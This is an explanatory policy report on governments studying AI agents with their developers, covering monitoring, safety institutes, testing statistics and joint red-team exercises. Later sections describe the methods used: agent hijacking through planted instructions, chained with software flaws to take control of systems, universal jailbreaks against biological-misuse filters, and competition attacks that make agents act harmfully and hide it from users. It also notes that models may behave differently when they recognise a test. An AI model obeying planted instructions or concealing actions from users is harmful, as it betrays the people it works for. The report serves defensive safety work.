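# How Governments Can Work with AI Agent Developers to Find Risks Early

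## What is being proposed and who would do it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. It is usually a language model connected to software tools. Agents write and run code, browse the web, order goods and manage customer accounts. In 2024 three researchers proposed that government agencies study agents together with the companies that build them, while the technology was still new. Several governments now have technical bodies that do part of that work.

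Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent handle its supplier payments. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks each one against an order, looks up the supplier's bank details and sets up the transfer. A thief posing as a supplier emails to ask for payment to a new account, and the agent updates the record and sends the money.

The manufacturer can see the invoice and the transfer, and some weeks later it hears from the angry supplier. It can't see whether the same trick has worked on other firms, and unless the product keeps a readable log, it may never learn why the agent accepted the email. The company that built the agent may hold a record of every step the agent took for this customer and thousands of others, but that record doesn't show that the new account belonged to a thief. The government has the least information. In the UK, the statistics office receives aggregated data from payment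 firms, and the financial regulator monitors whether payment services are running. The police may get a fraud report, but it may not mention an agent.

How much the builder sees depends on how the product reaches the customer. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) traced this along the supply chain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. The firm that makes the application receives its users' data. The host, whose servers run the underlying model, processes the same data. Customers often expect the host to respect their privacy, but it may still analyse the data in anonymised form for safety or commercial reasons. If the manufacturer had instead downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may copy) and run it on its own machines, no outside host would have held any record.

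In this case, the agent developer is the company that builds the model, the product around it, or both. The manufacturer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an agent in its own work or services. Agent behaviour means what the agent does across the whole task, including steps nobody asked for, such as overwriting the stored bank details. Human-agent interaction means how people instruct, trust, supervise, correct and rely on the agent. It includes whether a clerk checks the payment run before it goes out, and whether the clerk still does so after six months without a mistake.

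### Why acting differs from answering

Experts have no agreed definition of an agent, and agents differ from ordinary chatbots by degree. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop that settled on four characteristics. A system is more agentic if it pursues more complex goals, works in a more complex environment, plans and adapts more independently, and acts more directly. A system that breaks into a computer network by itself is more agentic than a chatbot advising a human hacker, and an AI that ran a company would be more agentic than one that managed someone's calendar.

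A language model by itself only produces text. Developers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that treats some of that text as commands to, for example, open a web page, run a program or send a payment. The scaffolding carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

That loop can make a mistake more harmful. If a chatbot gives a clerk the wrong account number, the clerk can still notice before paying. An agent that makes the same mistake sends the payment and continues the task as if it had been correct. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers, some of whom will try to manipulate them. Participants in CSET's workshop expected agents to make accidents more serious, help scammers and cybercriminals, and lead to disputes over responsibility. In the payments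 case, existing law on agency, contracts and negligence would have to determine whether the manufacturer, the maker of the product, the developer of the model or the bank bears the loss.

It also limits what anyone can learn from testing a model alone. The danger in the payments case depends on the permissions the manufacturer gave the agent, the emails that reached it and the habits of the people nearby. Stein and colleagues argue more generally that tools can extend an AI system's capabilities in unpredictable ways, and that no one can fully predict a system's effects after release from information gathered before it.

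### The 2024 proposal

In one sentence near the end of their paper, Stein and colleagues propose that government agencies work with the companies that build agents to study how agents behave and how people deal with them. They say this work should happen while the technology is still at an early stage, and that it should identify risks, inform the technical processes that reduce them, and reveal ways companies and individuals should adapt as agents spread.

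For the manufacturer, the first output might be the finding that agents of this type accept changes of bank details by email. The second might be a product change that stops the agent from paying a new account until a named person approves it. The third would be advice to companies that use such agents, for example to phone a supplier on a known number before changing its details. A developer can make the product change alone once it knows of the problem. A government agency is better placed to give the advice, which has to reach thousands of firms that have no particular dealings with the developer or that use a rival's product.

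Most of the paper concerns something broader, post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting information about how people use a released AI system and what effects it has. The paper separates this information into three kinds: which industries and products have adopted a model, what happens when people use those products, and what harms and near-misses follow. It proposes that governments connect all three and tie the results to specific safeguards. For example, learning that fraud losses rose among firms whose agents could edit supplier records would help a safety engineer much more than learning only that fraud losses rose last year.

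The paper therefore recommends that governments give priority to incident reporting, set up ways of gathering information, begin requesting particular data points while building the staff to analyse them, and support technical methods that make AI systems more visible. Agents come up under the last recommendation, which includes the sentence about working with developers. It also calls for agents to carry identifiers, so that people know they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it, and discusses the analysis of activity logs. The paper's table of data points for governments to request includes how far applications use tools such as web browsers, as a rough measure of how autonomously a system could operate. The paper concedes that a company may regard its choice of tools as proprietary.

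The one-sentence proposal doesn't specify which agencies should do the work, what developers should hand over, or who should read the results. The rest of the paper partly answers these questions. Governments can ask for information or compel developers to provide it. Asking is quicker and more flexible, but it depends on goodwill, and the companies that share most may not be the ones a government most needs to hear from. Compulsion brings broad compliance but usually requires legislation, and it works well only if officials already know enough to request the right information. The paper notes that the UK and US institutes had voluntary agreements to test models before release, and suggests extending that framework to cover information from after release.

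### The bodies that would do the work

The obvious candidates for this work are the AI safety institutes, government technical bodies that test and study advanced AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in the UK, the US and Japan. All three focus on the safety of advanced systems, and none has regulatory powers. Testing is their central activity, but they also do research, help develop standards, and connect governments, companies and researchers. In 2024 the UK institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

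Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began as a taskforce in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It took its present name in February 2025, when the government changed its approach to AI safety (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its published work ranges from cyber-attack simulations to a pilot study of office productivity, covering both the behaviour of agents and the people who use them.

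The American body has changed more. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would no longer face limits imposed in the name of national security. By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of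 its listed tasks concerns how people supervise or come to depend on agents, which is half of what the 2024 proposal asks governments to understand. Its independence is also in question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Sector regulators are in nearly the opposite position. A financial or data protection authority has legal powers over the firms in its field but usually has no access to the model. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, already monitors the up-time of payment providers and could take an interest in a payments agent without any new institution. But no sector regulator is a party to the UK memoranda described below, which are with the science and technology ministry, or to the US agreements, which are with the federal testing centre. Those two bodies have arrangements for examining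 agents, but they can't order a payment firm to explain itself as a financial regulator could.

Araujo and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models much as a safety institute does, but is also a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be monitored after release and serious incidents to be documented.

These technical bodies also share a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, and its members plan to focus particularly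 on agents next. Singapore's institute has also written about how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, which is more useful for agents.

### What developers agree to

The institutes can't demand access, so they negotiate voluntary agreements, in which a developer gives a government body access or information that the law doesn't require. The first American agreements date from August 2024. Under their terms, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The two sides would study risks and ways to reduce them, and the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies.

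By May 2026 the arrangement had grown to include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. As of May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

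The UK publishes its memoranda with developers, and the commitments in them are modest. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mostly with economic growth, public services and data centres. Its last section provides for technical exchange, which "may include" a new information-sharing programme with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is firmer. For 36 months, it gives UK AISI priority technical access to the company's frontier models and provides for an exchange of information on their real-world impacts. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for use of the Anthropic Economic Index, a source of data on how people use the company's models. All three memoranda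 are voluntary and not legally binding.

In practice, developers can give governments deeper access than these texts suggest. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Agreements elsewhere can be much more limited. Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) announces an agreement with Anthropic to exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods.

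The table shows which developers had a publicly announced arrangement with UK AISI or the US centre, going by the two governments' own announcements.

| Developer | With UK AISI | With the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model testing by November 2024; government memorandum February 2025 | August 2024, later renegotiated |
| OpenAI | Model testing by December 2024; government memorandum July 2025 | August 2024, later renegotiated |
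| Google DeepMind | Government memorandum and research agreement, December 2025, after about two years of collaboration | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| xAI | None listed by October 2026 | May 2026 |
| ElevenLabs (voice AI) | February 2026 | None announced by May 2026 |

In *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, Stanciuc (2026) described Meta in June 2026 as the only major US developer still resisting federal review.

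Most of this access is to models. None of the three UK memoranda or two US announcements includes a commitment to share logs from agents working for customers, which would explain the manufacturer's lost payment. The closest provisions are the Anthropic usage data and the exchange with Google DeepMind on real-world impacts. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* includes research on how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts. This is close to what Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop had in mind, though it covers conversation rather than delegated work.

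This kind of collaboration can yield several kinds of evidence. A joint test could show whether a payments agent acts on a forged email, and a trial with clerks could show whether they would catch the error. Usage data could show how many firms let agents move money. Consultations can collect what deployers have learned from problems they have had, and an incident investigation can reconstruct, step by step, how one payment went wrong.

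## Arguments for starting early and working with developers

The case for the 2024 proposal begins with the limits of testing, because governments would gain little by studying agents in use if developers could find every serious risk before release. It also depends on whether early findings stay useful, whether developers will share what they know, and whether a government has anything to add.

### How failures get past a test

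Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake, such as sending money to a thief because of a forged email, once in every 20,000 sessions. If the developer runs 2,000 test sessions before release, the chance of seeing the mistake at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^2,000, or about 9.5%. If customers run a million sessions after release, an average of 50 will contain the mistake.

Drug researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and they use a "rule of three" to handle it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n participants has the side effect, and n is larger than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. The 3 comes from the same arithmetic as the 9.5%. If a failure has probability p in each test, the chance of not seeing it in n tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after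 2,000 clean sessions, a developer can be 95% confident only that the agent fails less than once in about 670 sessions. A million live sessions could still contain 1,500 failures. The developer would need about 60,000 clean sessions to put the rate below one in 20,000 with the same confidence.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To get more information from each query, they estimate the probability p that the model will give a harmful answer each time it is asked. This probability is small but above zero even for queries the model nearly always refuses. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to forecast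 the risk at a much larger number. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts, which covered requests for instructions on making dangerous substances.

The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones. This is a strong assumption for an agent, which may encounter invoices, websites and office practices that no engineer thought to include in the tests.

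The 9.5% figure rests on the same assumption, but it understates testers' chances because they don't pick their sessions at random. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) that already suspects forged invoices can write 2,000 of them and will probably find the problem. The arithmetic is a much stronger argument about failures that nobody has thought to look for.

OpenAI has tried to find those by replaying real use. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common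 after release, the replay had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the replay could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real traffic, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

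GPT-5.1 introduced a new fault, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A replay would have caught this before release. But the replay made one large error, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million.

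Tests before release can therefore reveal some problems that depend on real use, but the most realistic of these tests is built from records of real use, which someone has to collect first. Agents are harder to test this way, because replaying a session could repeat actions such as sending a payment. For coding agents used by its own staff, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. When a third model was asked to pick out the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it did little better than chance. But OpenAI had its own code to work from. It would be harder to imitate the tools of an agent working for a manufacturer, because nobody is likely to have a copy of the company's inbox, bank account and accounts department.

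Live use has its own drawback, since failures aren't automatically identified. Some of the 50 victims won't notice, and others will blame a supplier. Even in drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Each failure also causes someone a real loss. These are reasons to examine live sessions systematically while there are thousands of them rather than millions.

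### Acting before habits harden

The longer companies use an agent, the more they build around it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes a 1980 description of the general problem by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. When a technology is new, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

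In the first week, the manufacturer could stop its agent from editing bank details by changing a setting. After three years, this could be harder because the manufacturer may have let most of its accounts staff go and promised its suppliers same-day payment. The model inside the agent is easier to change, since a developer that hosts it can update it for every customer at once. The parts that become hard to change are mostly the agent's jobs, permissions and connections to other software, so an early study should look at these.

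The dilemma gives only limited support for starting early. Its first half counts against the 2024 proposal, because if nobody can foresee the effects of a young technology, an early study may not find them either. The second half has many exceptions. Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that history refutes the extreme version, in which adequate control is impossible. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators and manufacturers began to clean them up, but they did bring emissions under control.

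Parson finds that societies manage risks more easily when the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar. They have more trouble when the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or when one name covers many different activities, as "artificial intelligence" does.

Companies can address some of the problems agents pose now, while others need study. Payment fraud by forged email is an old crime, and companies can already defend against it by phoning the supplier. But finding out how carefully a clerk still checks payments after six months without a mistake requires watching people at work. The word "agent" is also used loosely, which limits what any one study can show. A finding about payments may not help a hospital whose agent books appointments.

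According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge favoured making choices that are easy to correct and keeping other options open, rather than relying on better prediction. The manufacturer could do this by capping what the agent can pay and keeping two people who can run payments by hand. Genus and Stirling also fault Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over it. The 2024 proposal has a similar gap, because it assigns the work to government agencies and developers and mentions other companies and individuals only as needing to adapt.

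Early findings may also go out of date. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) quotes two economists who warned that regulators learn about firms only after a delay, by which time the information may be "of only limited relevance". The pace of AI releases makes this worse. The four OpenAI deployments in the replay study fell between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, although the company's changes to the models' instructions may partly explain this.

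Yet the same study contains evidence that some findings stay useful after a new model is released. On average, its replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than simply assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. So although an exact failure rate may be out of date within months, a rough picture of a model's faults can still apply to the next release. Findings about permissions should last longer. If agents that can edit bank details without approval sometimes pay thieves, a new model may do so less often, but the weakness remains until companies add an approval step.

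### What developers know and why they may not share it

Learning all this without developers would be slow and expensive for governments. Coglianese and colleagues explain that firms learn about their products' risks from their own tests, from complaints and from long familiarity. Firms know even more about which changes are feasible and what each would cost. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to establish that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. The agency's head, David Kessler, soon found much better information within the industry.

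Firms gladly share information that helps them, but they have reason to withhold the rest, or to avoid collecting it, because a regulator that knows more can demand more. Coglianese and colleagues treat this as a game between two firms. Both stay silent if each does best when neither shares information, but the silence is harder to maintain if one of them would gain from sharing.

Suppose one developer's agent already asks a person to confirm new bank details. That developer might tell a regulator how often unconfirmed changes lead to fraud, knowing that a rule requiring confirmation would cost its rivals more. A regulator can look for such differences in cost and use them. The paper describes its model as simplified because it treats disclosure as all or nothing. With agents, selective sharing may be the more common problem, since a developer can share only the accurate figures that make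 it look good.

Legal compulsion is only a partial way to get information, because firms under pressure tend to answer only the exact question they were asked. A cooperative source will answer follow-up questions and explain what officials have missed, though working this closely carries its own risks.

A comparison of forecasts about chatbots gives a rough measure of how much inside information helps. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent traffic. Outsiders can therefore learn a fair amount about chatbots from public data. The researchers say this would need to be tested separately for agents.

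Outsiders often lack basic facts about who uses agents, where, why and how. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this information "visibility" and argues that agents make it more necessary because an agent can take several consequential steps before a person notices.

Chan and colleagues assess three ways of getting it: real-time monitoring, identifiers, and activity logs. Stein and colleagues also discuss the last two. In the payments case, an identifier could have shown the bank that an agent had ordered the transfer. Monitoring might have stopped the payment, and a log could have shown that the agent read the forged email just before it changed the account. None of these would explain why the model accepted the email, which Chan and colleagues treat as a separate problem. They also do not recommend adopting the three measures immediately, because they want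 more work on the effects on privacy and the concentration of power.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) reaches a similar view through principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that deals with delegation. A principal hands over a task to an agent, traditionally a human. The agent usually knows more than the principal, so an employer can't be sure how able a job candidate is or, later, how well the employee has done the work. A company that uses an AI agent has the same two problems.

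The company must also leave the agent some discretion, because no instruction covers everything. "Pay our suppliers promptly" doesn't cover what to do when a supplier's account number changes. The agent may pass part of the task to other agents, which the company knows even less about. The company also can't be sure the agent will act in its interests. Kolt points out that the most advanced agents come from for-profit companies and don't consistently act in their users' best interests.

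Employers deal with these problems through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents. A share of the profits doesn't motivate software, and agents often fail because they lack competence, not because they have bad motives. Monitoring takes a lot of effort when an agent works faster than people can follow, and it can defeat the purpose of delegating the work. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they could have the same faults.

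This is a good explanation of why the manufacturer can't solve its problem just by watching more closely. It is a weaker argument for involving the government, because a developer or a private auditor could do the watching instead.

The developer may not have the missing information either. OpenAI's main replay results left out traffic from its business version of ChatGPT and from the interface that other companies use to build its models into their products, so they exclude much of how a manufacturer would use an agent. Logs also won't show that a clerk decided not to make a phone call, which the deployer is much better placed to find out. A study that involves only governments and developers would therefore miss a good deal of human-agent interaction.

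### What a government can add

A developer sees at most its own customers' sessions. Suppose a new scam succeeds once in 200,000 sessions, and five developers each handle 200,000 sessions a month. Each developer will have one case a month on average. In a given month, each has about a 26% chance of having at least two cases, enough to give some hint of a pattern. If all five sent their cases to a single agency, the agency would have about a 96% chance of having at least two. This assumes that someone recognises each case as a scam, which is often the harder part.

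Some harms may be visible only in a comparison across companies. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Bias might be hard to detect in one company's hiring decisions but clear across many companies. Agents built on the same model may also share a weakness, so that one trick works on the customers of several products. A single agent may also provide both financial and legal services, which different regulators oversee.

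Developers could pool their records without a government's help, but they have reasons to keep them private. Stein and colleagues observe that figures on where customers use AI can reveal commercial opportunities to competitors, and that details of incidents can help criminals. They suggest that governments could encourage voluntary reports by acting as a neutral party. Governments also have the authority to require reports and the resources to follow them up. A private body could serve as the neutral party if companies trusted it. Civil society groups already run databases of AI incidents, but these rely on public sources.

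Governments also have security expertise that a developer may lack. Their intelligence and police services follow criminal groups and foreign hackers, and the US testing agreements give other agencies a way to take part. This expertise helps most with deliberate attacks, such as a campaign of forged invoices against many firms, and much less with understanding why a clerk stops checking payments.

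Finally, a public agency has duties to people who aren't a developer's customers, such as a supplier that uses no agent and is still waiting to be paid. How far the agency can act on those duties depends on its remit. A warning about clerks who no longer check payments would fall outside the US centre's listed tasks, so it would probably have to come from another body.

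## Government tests of agents with developers' help

A joint test starts when a developer gives government staff access to a product, often before the public can use it. The developer's engineers explain how the system works and what safeguards it has. The testers then try an attack, or put the agent in a realistic scenario and watch what it does. When they find a problem, they send the developer a report detailed enough to reproduce it. The developer changes the product, and the testers test it again.

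To test the payments agent, the testers might use a copy of the product connected to a dummy bank account. They would send it invoices containing planted instructions and record which ones led it to change a supplier's details. The developer could then train the model to ignore such instructions, filter incoming emails or add an approval step. The retest should include new invoices written to get round the change, because a fix can stop the reported attack but not a close variant.

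### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 the US centre, newly renamed CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released that month. The agent could browse websites, run code and read files in a user's connected accounts. Users might be logged in to their email or bank while it worked.

This exposes such a product to agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one text, with no reliable boundary between them.

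According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had trained the model to resist planted instructions, added automated monitors, and made the agent ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases. On sensitive sites such as an online bank, the agent paused if the user stopped watching. These other safeguards were needed because training did not stop every attack. In OpenAI's tests of attacks that tried to make the agent fetch private data and send it out, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent. Several outside organisations also tried to hijack the agent during its development.

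CAISI still found two new vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). CAISI's team used early access to learn how the system fitted together, then attacked the released version. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used the vulnerabilities to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

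CAISI at first thought these conventional software flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's design had other protections. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack, which got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and made the flaws exploitable. The complete attack worked about half the time.

The work needed people who understood both software security and AI. A software specialist might have recorded the flaws as harmless, as CAISI first did. A specialist in manipulating language models might have hijacked the agent without realising that this could lead to control of a computer. CAISI's team had both skills and also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the vulnerabilities.

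A success rate of 50% is high for an attacker who can approach many users. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix. The test couldn't show whether criminals had tried anything similar on real users, since a red team learns only what its own attacks can do.

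Nearly all the public detail comes from the company that CAISI tested. CAISI (2025) confirmed in a short statement that its work had led to concrete security improvements, but referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. Such posts may overrepresent quick fixes, because a company that took six months to fix a problem would have less reason to write about it.

### Testing safeguards against misuse

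UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 against users who ask for help with a biological weapon. In these cases the user is the attacker, whereas in a hijacking the user is usually the victim.

ChatGPT Agent had several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged content related to biology, and a second model checked whether that content was dangerous. OpenAI could also ban a user's account. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat safeguards across many harmful requests.

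OpenAI gave the testers much more than an ordinary account:

- prototypes of its safeguards, before release
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of its monitoring models, meaning the reasoning they write out before reaching a decision

OpenAI also turned off some protections so that UK AISI could examine the remaining ones separately. It disabled account bans too, which might otherwise have cut the testing short.

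The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the time ChatGPT Agent came out in July, the testers had found seven universal attacks over four rounds, and OpenAI had patched them all.

Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. One set of flaws came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful inputs or outputs pass without triggering moderation. UK AISI could find these flaws only because it tested the complete product rather than the model alone.

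Transformer's news article *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called this the first known case of a government body directly making a model safer. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, objected that once OpenAI had fixed the flaws testers found, nobody could tell how hard it would be to find more.

OpenAI later gave a partial answer. It reported that towards the end of the collaboration, universal attacks needed sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. A real attacker would therefore probably lose their account before finishing. But OpenAI gives no figures for the flags or the hours each new attack took. The hours would be worth publishing, because a steady rise from round to round would be much better evidence of progress than a count of patched flaws.

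The special access made UK AISI's search for flaws more efficient, but it also made the results a poor guide to how often misuse would succeed. Real attackers can't read the monitor's reasoning or turn off bans, so some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for them to discover.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both governments. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to catch attempts to get dangerous help from its models. The testers received models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against better-protected ones. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell after each attempt whether they were getting closer.

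Government testers got past early versions of the filters with misleading annotations and with disguised or coded requests. Anthropic patched the annotation weakness and improved its detection of coded text. After the testers found one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. Such a change should last longer than a patch for one exploit. It also suggests that the testers had found a design mistake that more patching might never have corrected.

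Both companies concluded that ongoing work with testers finds more than a single test before release. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. UK AISI says its side of the work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. These purposes do not include the 2024 proposal's aim of showing companies and individuals how to adapt.

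### How often hijacking works

A single successful attack shows that an agent has a weakness, but measuring how vulnerable the agent is takes many attacks, and the result depends heavily on who carries them out.

American and British testers demonstrated this in January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. For CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, they used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in settings such as an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text planted to make it do something else. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

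The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. A low attack success rate on a published test may therefore show only that a model resists published attacks.

The testers also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have stayed difficult despite the repetition. The average is also a poor guide to the risk from any one task, because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a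 ransom.

Public competitions bring in many more attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run several with government support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one, which collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of those attacks made an agent break its rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that focused on hijacking. UK AISI and several developers sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis.

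The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the same way, a payments agent could change an account number and report that it had paid every invoice as usual. Users could find the change in the full log, but few would read it.

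The competition attracted 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2% of attempts) and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

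A manufacturer can't use these rates to predict how many hostile emails will work. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers usually don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper limit on vulnerability to a single attempt. This is reasonable for an average attacker, but it may understate the danger from a skilled one, because the rates count every beginner's failed experiments. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate therefore reflects how hard it was to find a working attack more than how reliable that attack was once found.

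There are other reasons for caution. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those without it. Extended reasoning gave some protection in the one model they tested with and without it.

The comparison between models is more useful, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. A model's score on difficult science questions was a poor guide to its resistance to attack, and two models with nearly equal scores had attack success rates of 4.8% and 8.5%. A firm therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the safest to handle its payments.

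Some attacks also worked on more than one model. Those that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small wording changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They gave UK AISI and CAISI the full set, which no single developer has.

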